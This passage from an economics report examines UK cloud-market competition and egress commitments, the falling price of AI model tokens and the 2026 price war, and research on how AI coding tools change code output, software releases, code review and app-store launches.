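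Operating profit is profit before interest and tax. Capital employed includes buildings, servers and network equipment, less items such as customers' advance payments. The second percentage is the cost of capital, or the return that investors could expect from something equally risky. Amazon and Microsoft have little long-term debt, so the CMA used the return that shareholders require:

required return = risk-free rate + β × (expected market return − risk-free rate)

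β measures how strongly the company's shares move with the stock market. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3%, the expected market return is 8% and β is 1.2. Shareholders then require 3% + 1.2 × 5% = 9%. They receive their return after corporation tax, so if the tax rate is 25%, the business has to earn 9% ÷ 0.75 = 12% before tax.

Amazon's accounts allow a rough version of the comparison. In 2023 AWS made an operating profit of $24.6 billion on sales of $90.8 billion and ended the year with assets of $108.5 billion, a return on assets of about 23%. If its cost of capital was 12%, a profit of about $13 billion would have satisfied investors. The remaining $11.6 billion was about 13% of sales.

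More competition might cut prices by less than 13%. AWS may have lower costs than any rival could achieve, in which case it would keep some of its profit even in a competitive market.

The two companies disputed the method. Microsoft said that profits were inflated because both companies had decided to spread the cost of servers over more years. The CMA replied that this raises profit at first but also keeps more capital on the books, so the effects largely offset each other. AWS wanted to count its brand and goodwill (the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets) as capital. The CMA left out goodwill partly because a buyer may pay extra for a company it expects to earn monopoly profits, and counting that payment as capital would make those profits look normal.

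Microsoft's objection about early investment is harder to dismiss. Microsoft said the CMA had ignored much of the cost of building its cloud business, because the original equipment had worn out before 2018. The CMA answered that it had also left out the income from that equipment, and that the equipment was no longer in use. But a new business may lose money for years, and investors will fund it only if they expect high returns later. Google's cloud division did not report a profit until 2023. Calculating the return over the whole life of the investment would account for early losses, although the CMA did not expect the result to be very different. AWS and Microsoft kept spending heavily on new equipment throughout the period, and their returns stayed high for so long that early losses are unlikely to fully explain them.

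The CMA illustrated the cost of weak competition to UK customers by assuming that prices were 5% too high. On that assumption, the £10.5 billion that customers spent would have been £10 billion in a competitive market, a difference of £500 million a year. The same calculation gives about £200 million for an overcharge of 2% and £950 million for one of 10%. People sometimes quote the £500 million as the actual cost, but the CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge. Its illustration also leaves out customers who would have used more computing at a lower price.

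### Attempts to make switching easier

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have allowed it to impose rules on each company. Both companies rejected the group's conclusions, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Microsoft argued that the market had never been so competitive and objected that the recommendations left out Google. Amazon said in *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) that it was disappointed, and pointed to the industry's growth and the changes AI was bringing. The CMA had considered the argument about AI and found that AI still played little part in customers' choice of cloud provider.

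In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open the cloud investigations and accepted voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists these commitments.

- **Leaving a provider.** UK customers can move their data out free over 180 days. The limit had been 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers no longer have to leave altogether, since the offer also covers moving a single service.
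- **Using two clouds.** Both companies will charge UK customers no more than cost for moving data between their own cloud and a rival's.
- **Connecting clouds.** AWS and Microsoft will link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. AWS will let customers move a limited amount of data over these links for free.

The commitments did not address Microsoft's licensing. The CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly for that reason.

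Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's decision sensible and pragmatic, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. But both companies agreed to write the egress terms into UK contracts, so customers have some protection even if the CMA takes no further action. The commitments on technical compatibility are vaguer, so a customer would find it harder to show that a company had broken them.

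*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both companies had dropped the fees for customers who leave and had begun linking their data centres to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA also wants customers to be able to manage logins across several clouds and move programs between providers with less work. In November it began collecting evidence from developers on both subjects. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

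Under the European Union's Data Act, cloud providers may currently charge departing customers no more than the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 the Act will ban all switching charges, including egress fees, according to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026). Customers will still bear their own costs of moving, and providers may still charge, at cost, for data that customers transfer while using two clouds in parallel.

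Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call abolishing egress fees "benignly unproductive". That is a little harsh, since the fees matter to firms that store a lot of data or use several clouds, but for many firms they are a small part of the cost of leaving. Suppose the firm with 100 terabytes needs two programmers for three months to adapt its systems, at $150,000 a year each. Their time costs $75,000, compared with at most $9,000 for the data transfer.

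AI coding tools could make switching easier than the new rules do. If they halved the programmers' work, the firm would save $37,500, more than four times the abolished fee. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree", and AWS and Microsoft already offer AI tools that help customers move. Most of the companies' early migration tools were designed to move customers from their own machines to the cloud, so they may be less useful to customers leaving a provider. The CMA has asked both companies for data on how many customers use the new arrangements, which should eventually show whether the switching rate has risen above 1%.

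## The price of using AI models

Businesses pay for AI models by the unit, much as they do for cloud computing, and the supplier runs the machines. The price per unit fell steeply in 2026, but many firms' bills rose because they used far more units. Households mostly pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so changes in the unit price affect them less directly.

### How companies sell the use of a model

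A company that builds a model into its software usually connects to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The supplier charges one rate for input tokens (the text the customer sends) and a higher rate for output tokens (the text the model writes). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the typical model's output price was three times its input price. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that text too.

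Suppliers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, often by 90%. Willison (2026) used about 59 million tokens of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day the model came out. About 98% of them were repeated text, so the discount cut the bill from about $600 to $83.

Closed models are sold only by their creators and by cloud companies under contract with them, nearly always at the same price. Any company with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, the number of companies running models grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers sold open-weight models, and their prices for the same model often differed widely.

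Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, commonly $20, $100 or $200, to use a model up to a limit.

### Why a cheaper token can mean a dearer task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a firm uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and the model uses 100,000 tokens to suggest a fix for a bug, which costs $1. The price then falls by 90%, to $1 per million, but the firm switches to an AI agent that reads the whole program, writes the fix, tests it and tries again when a test fails. The agent uses 2 million tokens, twenty times as many, so the task costs $2.

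The firm may still be better off, because it now gets a working fix. A suggestion alone would have cost it 10 cents. The price of the same ability has therefore fallen by 90%, while the cost of the task has doubled.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the cost of running its tests on each model. Willison reports these figures from October 2026.

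| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $2 | $10 | $2,407 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3 | $15 | $3,658 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | $5,324 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 | $13,129 |

Opus 5.5 charged 60% less per token than GPT-6 Astra but cost 64% more to test.

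A supplier can even change the size of a token. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same standard price as the model before it, $3 per million input tokens, but split text into smaller pieces. Willison found that an English document took 42% more tokens and a Chinese one only 1% more. At the introductory price of $2, the English document still cost slightly less to process than before, but at the standard price it would have cost 42% more.

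### How far prices have fallen

Demirer and colleagues collected prices for several hundred models on OpenRouter from July 2023 to December 2025, along with usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They measured ability with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, then tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each level. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks on average.

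Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract, reprinted by the journal's managing editor (Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*), also puts the fall at roughly a thousandfold. According to the extracts in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the article attributes the fall to competition, better hardware and software for running the models, and models that need less computation.

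The figure probably overstates the saving on actual work. It is based on the price per input token, not the number of tokens a model needs, and newer models often use many tokens because they reason at length. AI companies can also train models for well-known tests, so a cheap model that matches GPT-4's score may be less useful than GPT-4 was.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. These rates are much slower, probably because the models in each tier keep improving.

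Few buyers saw the prices they paid fall a thousandfold. In 2025 the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The ability score of the model behind the typical token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, so customers were getting better models for about the same money, as PC buyers had done. A firm that kept using the same closed model gained very little, because closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models, weighted by use.

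### The price war of 2026

Prices for the top models were rising early in the year. OpenAI's main model in March, GPT-5.4, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and its successor, GPT-5.5, cost exactly twice as much. In *AI Model Inflation*, Tunguz reports that Google had also raised the price of all its models, and suggests that suppliers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and raise them when cash is tight.

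By summer, companies with growing AI bills were moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released lower-cost models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026).

| Type of model | Earlier model and price (input/output) | Latest model and price, November 2026 | Fall in input price |
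|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most capable | GPT-6 Astra, $10/$50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8/$40 | 20% |
| Anthropic, most capable | Claude Fable 5, $10/$50 | Claude Fable 5.2, $8/$40 | 20% |
| OpenAI, general use | GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, $5/$30 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2/$10 | 60% |
| OpenAI, cheapest | GPT-5.6 Luna at launch, $1/$6 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10/$0.50 | 90% |
| Anthropic, cheapest | Claude Haiku 4.5, $1/$5 | Claude Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, $0.10/$0.50 | 90% |

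The cheapest models, which have the most close substitutes, had the largest price cuts. In November Meta launched a small model, also at $0.10 and $0.50. Three rivals then charged the same price, as one would expect of a commodity, although their models still differ in quality and in how many tokens they use.

OpenAI credited the July price cuts to greater efficiency, reporting in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) that recent engineering work had reduced the cost of running its models by 20% and made them over 15% more efficient at generating tokens. Together these would lower costs by about 30%, which could explain the 20% cut to its mid-range model, Terra, but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements. If those had already made Luna cheap to run, the launch price included a large markup that competition removed. Otherwise, OpenAI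 may now be selling Luna below cost. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at the old price Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

Some low prices were temporary. Google launched its two best Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10, and scheduled those prices to double on 1 December. Others required customers to share data. In August Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, but only 10 cents to customers who let it use their data to improve its products.

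### Subscriptions and coding plans

OpenAI left its subscription prices unchanged when it cut the prices of Luna and Terra, and of Sol in August (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model*). Subscribers to its coding and office tools could do more with Luna and Terra before reaching their usage limits. That helps heavy users, but someone who asks a few questions a day never reaches the limit and saves nothing. Light users gained more from a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI brought to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, against $20 for the standard plan.

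Programmers' subscriptions became less generous in some respects. A flat fee works when customers cost similar amounts to serve, but a coding agent can run for hours on a single instruction. In June 2025 Cursor, a popular AI code editor, replaced an allowance of 500 requests a month with $20 worth of model use. It later apologised and refunded customers who had received unexpected charges. GitHub also used to meter Copilot by the number of requests. In April 2026 GitHub introduced limits based on tokens, temporarily stopped accepting new individual subscribers, and restricted the best Claude model to its $39 plan.

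Individual subscribers can still get tokens worth far more than they pay. Willison estimated in June that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on plans that cost him $100 each. Competition has helped preserve such offers. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because computing power was short, but made it a permanent part of the $100 and $200 plans after OpenAI released a rival. Subscribers on the $20 plan had to pay for it separately.

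Large companies can't buy these plans, so they pay by the token. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Willison calculated that if an engineer reached the limit on two tools every month, the tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year, or about 11% of a typical Uber engineer's pay in the United States.

### Do lower prices lead to higher spending?

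Whether a price cut raises total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Spending stays about the same if the elasticity is exactly 1 and rises if it is higher.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how use responds to price by comparing companies that sell the same open model. After allowing for speed and for lasting differences between sellers, they found that a seller whose price was 1% lower sold 1.11% more tokens. At that elasticity, halving the price multiplies use by 2.16 and raises spending by 8%. The margin of error puts the elasticity between about 0.7 and 1.5, so a price cut could either raise or lower spending. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

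The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because a seller that cuts its price takes some customers from others, and sellers can't all do this at once. If the market's elasticity were 0.5, halving every price would increase use by 41% and reduce spending by 29%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but they leave open what happens once firms have had time to find new uses for AI.

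OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use before and during a summer promotion that, together with OpenAI's own price cuts, made Luna 90% cheaper and Terra 60% cheaper for most of the period. Use of Luna grew 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, so spending rose by roughly 40% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but was not yet discounted, rose by only 11%. However, Luna and Terra took about three quarters of their added market share from other companies' models, so the response across the whole market was much smaller.

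Over longer periods, spending has risen. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled about 250 trillion tokens a month by the summer, compared with just over 100 trillion in nearly all of 2025, while its income per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter takes a fixed percentage of what customers spend, so the average price they paid per token probably fell by about as much. Lower prices explain only part of the growth, because models also became able to do longer and more valuable tasks.

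### Did buyers miss out on $24.8 billion?

In 2025 open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same ability score, yet most customers chose closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to calculate what this cost them. (Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation.)

1. **Finding the gap.** On OpenRouter, closed models handled 80% of tokens and received over 95% of the money. They cost six times as much on average and scored about 10% better.
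2. **Switching customers on paper.** Whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests than the closed model a customer had used, Nagle and Yue moved that use to the open model. The saving was $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter.
3. **Scaling up.** They took an outside estimate that the whole market was worth $35.1 billion and assumed that about 70% of it could be saved, which gives $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market and the share saved give $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

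OpenRouter accounts for less than 1% of the market, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Large customers often pay less per token than the list price, as TSE Reflect's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) explains, so they would have saved less by switching. The calculation also assumes that prices would have stayed the same if most of the market had moved to open models, but the companies that run those models might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone.

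The larger problem is that test scores may not capture what buyers value. Suppose a closed model costs 60 cents a task and an open one costs 10 cents. If each failure takes $20 of an employee's time, the open model loses its advantage once it fails on 2.5 more tasks per hundred than the closed one. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) estimated that a typical business task, including the cost of failures, costs $2.56 on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models, and $5.83 on the cheapest. The result depends heavily on the value of staff time, so it would not apply to a task such as sorting emails, where mistakes cost little.

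Buyers' behaviour suggests that some differences between models matter to them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, replaced Claude 3.5 almost token for token and hardly affected the use of rival models. Anthropic's customers evidently didn't regard those rivals as close substitutes. The customers who moved to Luna and Terra in 2026 were much more willing to switch supplier for a lower price, at least for routine work.

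Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate unmeasured quality from habit, distrust of foreign models or the cost of switching, so their $24.8 billion is best read as an upper estimate of what better-informed buyers could have saved at 2025 prices. Most of that saving would have been a transfer from closed-model suppliers to their customers, who were mainly firms.

### Open models in 2026

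Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed coding model. Use of open models has since grown. Sacra estimates that the volume going through Chinese models, most of them open-weight, rose sevenfold between March and August 2026.

Their share may have risen much less, because total use was also growing quickly. OpenRouter's revenue grew by 29% a month for four months, reaching 2.8 times its starting level. If the 60% fall in the average price happened over the same months, total tokens also rose about sevenfold. OpenRouter's figures leave out firms that run open models on their own machines, so they understate firms' use of these models.

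The price gap between open and closed models has narrowed at both ends of the market. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, but it cost $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Among cheaper models, Luna's July price was lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's for input and higher for output, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026).

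Companies selling access to open-weight models don't always compete freely. The licence for Kimi K3 requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. When Moonshot published the weights, seven companies offered the model on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot.

Customers who never use an open model have still benefited, because the threat of losing them gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to cut prices. Nagle and Yue's estimate doesn't include this benefit. A firm that spent $100,000 a year on Luna at the launch price would have saved $80,000 a year after July without changing supplier.

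### Market power in models and chips

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Du finds that the score for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086, the equivalent of going from about two equal companies to nearly five. Markets for particular uses are more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues put programming, health and marketing at between 3,000 and 5,000 on OpenRouter in 2025, and translation close to 8,000.

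A high score is less worrying when the leader keeps changing. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. But the number of companies making closed models stayed at ten from April onwards, and training a leading model is so expensive that few others could join them. Some low prices may also depend on Meta's other business. PitchBook thinks Meta sells its Muse Spark models near or below cost to commoditise a market it doesn't need to profit from, since it makes its money from advertising. Microsoft had a similar reason to give away its browser.

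The chip market is more concentrated. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, made a net profit of $72.9 billion on sales of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, a net margin of 56%, compared with 41% at Microsoft in 2000. Nvidia's production costs were about a quarter of what it charged for its chips. If competition had lowered prices until production costs were half the price, chips would have cost buyers half as much. A company that spends 40% of its costs on chips could then run a model for 20% less. The saving would be large in dollars but small compared with the fall in the price of a given ability since 2023. Nvidia also has to pay for research out of its gross margin. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives some large buyers an alternative.

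Market power does more harm when it exists at several stages of supply, as in the earlier example, where an AI provider and a software company each added a markup. The table adds a chip maker with no rivals and assumes that the $20 cost of the service is entirely the cost of making the chips.

| Stages with a monopoly | Price to users | Copies sold | Users' surplus | Suppliers' surplus | Surplus lost |
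|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Two | $80 | 20 | $200 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Three | $90 | 10 | $50 | $700 | $2,450 |

The last column shows the welfare lost to market power, which is the value of the copies that people would buy at cost but don't buy at the higher price. With three monopolies, this loss is more than three quarters of the possible surplus, and the suppliers together earn less than half of what a single monopolist would. Actual losses should be much smaller, because AI companies compete hard for many customers and large buyers negotiate contracts that reduce stacked markups. Users gain equally from competition at any one stage, so cheaper models from China can lower the price of a program even if Nvidia's margins don't change.

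## How much more software AI has produced, and how much of it is used

Cheap AI models help software users only if developers use them to make more, better or cheaper programs. By early 2026, programmers who used AI tools were writing several times as much code as before but releasing only modestly more software. Newly published apps as a group were attracting no more use than new apps had in earlier years.

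### From lines of code to releases

The most detailed evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's private data on who used its tools.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, from early 2025, edit whole files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, work on a task alone and return a finished change for a person to review.

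Programmers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so simply comparing their output before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier. The matched developer had been active on the same calendar date, had saved a similar number of code changes in the previous 11 weeks, and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. They used the earlier year because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

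The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved code changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
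| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The last column adds up the effects of the three generations. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% comes from the other two.

Counting lines of code overstates the increase in software output, because AI tends to write longer code than a person would for the same job. Counting releases may understate it, because a release counts once no matter how many improvements it contains.

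The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so developers who produce little count as much as those who produce a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Releases did not measurably increase among the 10% of developers who had released software most often. Total releases therefore probably rose by less than the table suggests.

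To check that they weren't just measuring busy periods, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two non-AI tools. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, were more active only briefly. New users of Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. That is far below the 109% increase for interactive agents, so the increase in coding looks real.

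The evidence on releases is weaker. Releases rose by 12% among Docker users and 20% among users of interactive agents, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Docker may itself help people release software, in which case it is too strict a test. But the effect also varied a lot between AI tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

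The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models released since. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among its first adopters after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, so later models may have had larger effects on releases too.

### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of bottlenecks. Software passes through six layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with human effort, such as reviewing changes, testing them and deciding what to build.

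The result depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame, and more of one input alone adds no output. The higher σ is, the more easily one input replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

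For one layer, the formula is:

growth in output = [w × Aʳ + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the layer below has grown, and w is that input's weight. With σ at 0.25, r is −3. Suppose the two inputs are weighted equally, so w is 0.5, and people put in the same effort as before.

- If the amount of code doubles, output grows by a factor of (0.5 × ⅛ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, or 21%.
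- If it grows tenfold, output rises by just under 26%.
- If it grows without limit, the first term disappears and output grows by a factor of 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, or 26%.

If human effort doubled along with the code, output would double.

The weight that best fits the data is 0.75, which raises the limit for one layer to 59%. But extra code must pass through five more layers before release. Applying the formula five times gives a limit of about 9% on releases, however much code AI writes. Interactive agents did better than that, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing a change for review.

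These limits are rough. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the six autocomplete figures in the table, assumed that every layer works the same way, and held human effort at each layer fixed. In practice, a programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time testing it. AI is also taking over some of the later work, which eases the bottleneck.

### What happened inside one company

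Public projects on GitHub leave out most commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed within a year. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

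The average active developer at one company submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.1. Developers' output rose by a factor of about 1.5 after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could be due to better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated. AI's true effect could therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.1. This effect was also close to a best case, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

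Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older repositories it rose by 12%, though that increase may be due to chance. Established products often depend on old code, so their users may have gained less than the overall figure suggests.

Checking the work became the bottleneck, as the model predicts. The number of changes at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to check. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

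Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults that someone repairs later or that nobody notices. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites an analysis by CodeRabbit of 470 changes to open-source projects, which found an average of 10.8 problems in AI-assisted changes and 6.5 in the others. CodeRabbit sells code-review software, so it has an interest in finding problems.

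The extra output was fairly cheap. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per change. But He and colleagues had no data on what the changes were worth to the company's customers.

### New apps and their users

App stores show more clearly what software reaches households. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces up to May 2026. To measure use, they totalled the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months.

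| Marketplace | New programs a month | Use in first three months | Share with almost no users, start to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, then about 100,000 by April 2026 | Ratings roughly flat | Fewer than 10 ratings: 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | Over 120,000 in mid-2020, 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Downloads roughly flat | Fewer than 100 downloads: a small rise |
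| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Downloads fell, as they had before | Fewer than 10 downloads: 18% to 31% |
| SourceForge (mainly desktop programs) | No acceleration | Not reported | Not reported |

Apple's store had the clearest surge in new apps. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that 60% more iPhone apps came out in December 2025 than a year earlier, after three years with almost no growth.

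A long decline on Google Play ended around the time coding agents spread. The figures are harder to interpret because Google removes many apps.

Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common. Extensions are small programs, so autocomplete may already have made them much easier to write. SourceForge is an older site, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that its developers use AI less.

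They conclude that the extra apps have done little for users, because total use hasn't risen as it would have if AI had produced new hits or thousands of small successes. They also argue that users haven't found apps that suit them better, because a growing share of new apps attract almost nobody.

The number of new apps that people use can rise while their share falls, so the last step doesn't follow. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps rose by 60% over the same period, the number with at least 10 ratings rose by about 7%. The share of new Chrome extensions with at least 10 downloads fell from 82% to 69%. A 19% rise in the number of new extensions would have been enough to offset that fall, and the actual rise was probably larger.

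Flat use also doesn't rule out that people are finding software that suits them better. If someone who would have downloaded one new budgeting app downloads a better one instead, total downloads stay the same.

The figures also exclude improvements to existing apps. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* reports that experienced developers are updating their existing apps faster as well as releasing new ones. For someone who uses the same few apps every day, those updates may matter more than new apps.

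### Are the new apps poor, or just hard to find?

Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons why use has stayed flat, though the data can't separate them. AI may have made it worthwhile to publish programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, many of which may be poor or unfinished. Or the programs may be good enough, but people don't come across them because search results and recommendations don't show more programs than before.

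*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) compares the number and quality of new products launched before and after the release of ChatGPT. AI drew in more people working alone, but quality did not change in step with the number of products, and teams still made the best ones. MacStories, however, had seen no meaningful drop in the quality of the apps that developers pitched to it. This is weak evidence about the average app, since developers who write to reviewers have probably taken some care.

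It is hard to judge the quality of AI-made software directly because stores rarely show how a program was made. Steam, the main shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024. But *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) points out that the rule covers any use of AI during production. A game with a few AI-drawn pictures gets the same label as one that AI wrote entirely, and 60% of disclosures concern visual material. Some developers who use AI don't disclose it, so games with and without the label look more alike than games made with and without AI really are.

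People probably also miss products they would like. Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025), in *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information*, estimate how much buyers lose when they lack full information and so buy some things they regret and pass over others they would have enjoyed. According to Waldfogel's list of *Recent publications*, perfect information could raise consumer surplus from video games by more than players currently spend on them. This is an upper limit, because nobody will ever have perfect information, but it does show that a good program can go unused.

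The apps of 2025 should gain users as reviews and recommendations build up if discovery is the main problem, but most never will if the problem is quality. Three months is too short to tell which. Poor quality or lack of effort seems the more likely explanation at the very bottom of the market, because a developer can usually get 10 downloads of a free browser extension by telling a few friends. Finding a few hundred strangers who need it is much harder, so slow discovery may matter more at that level.

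### Why more variety can help when average quality falls

E-book releases on Amazon also surged, from 80,000–100,000 a month in 2020 to about 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT launched.

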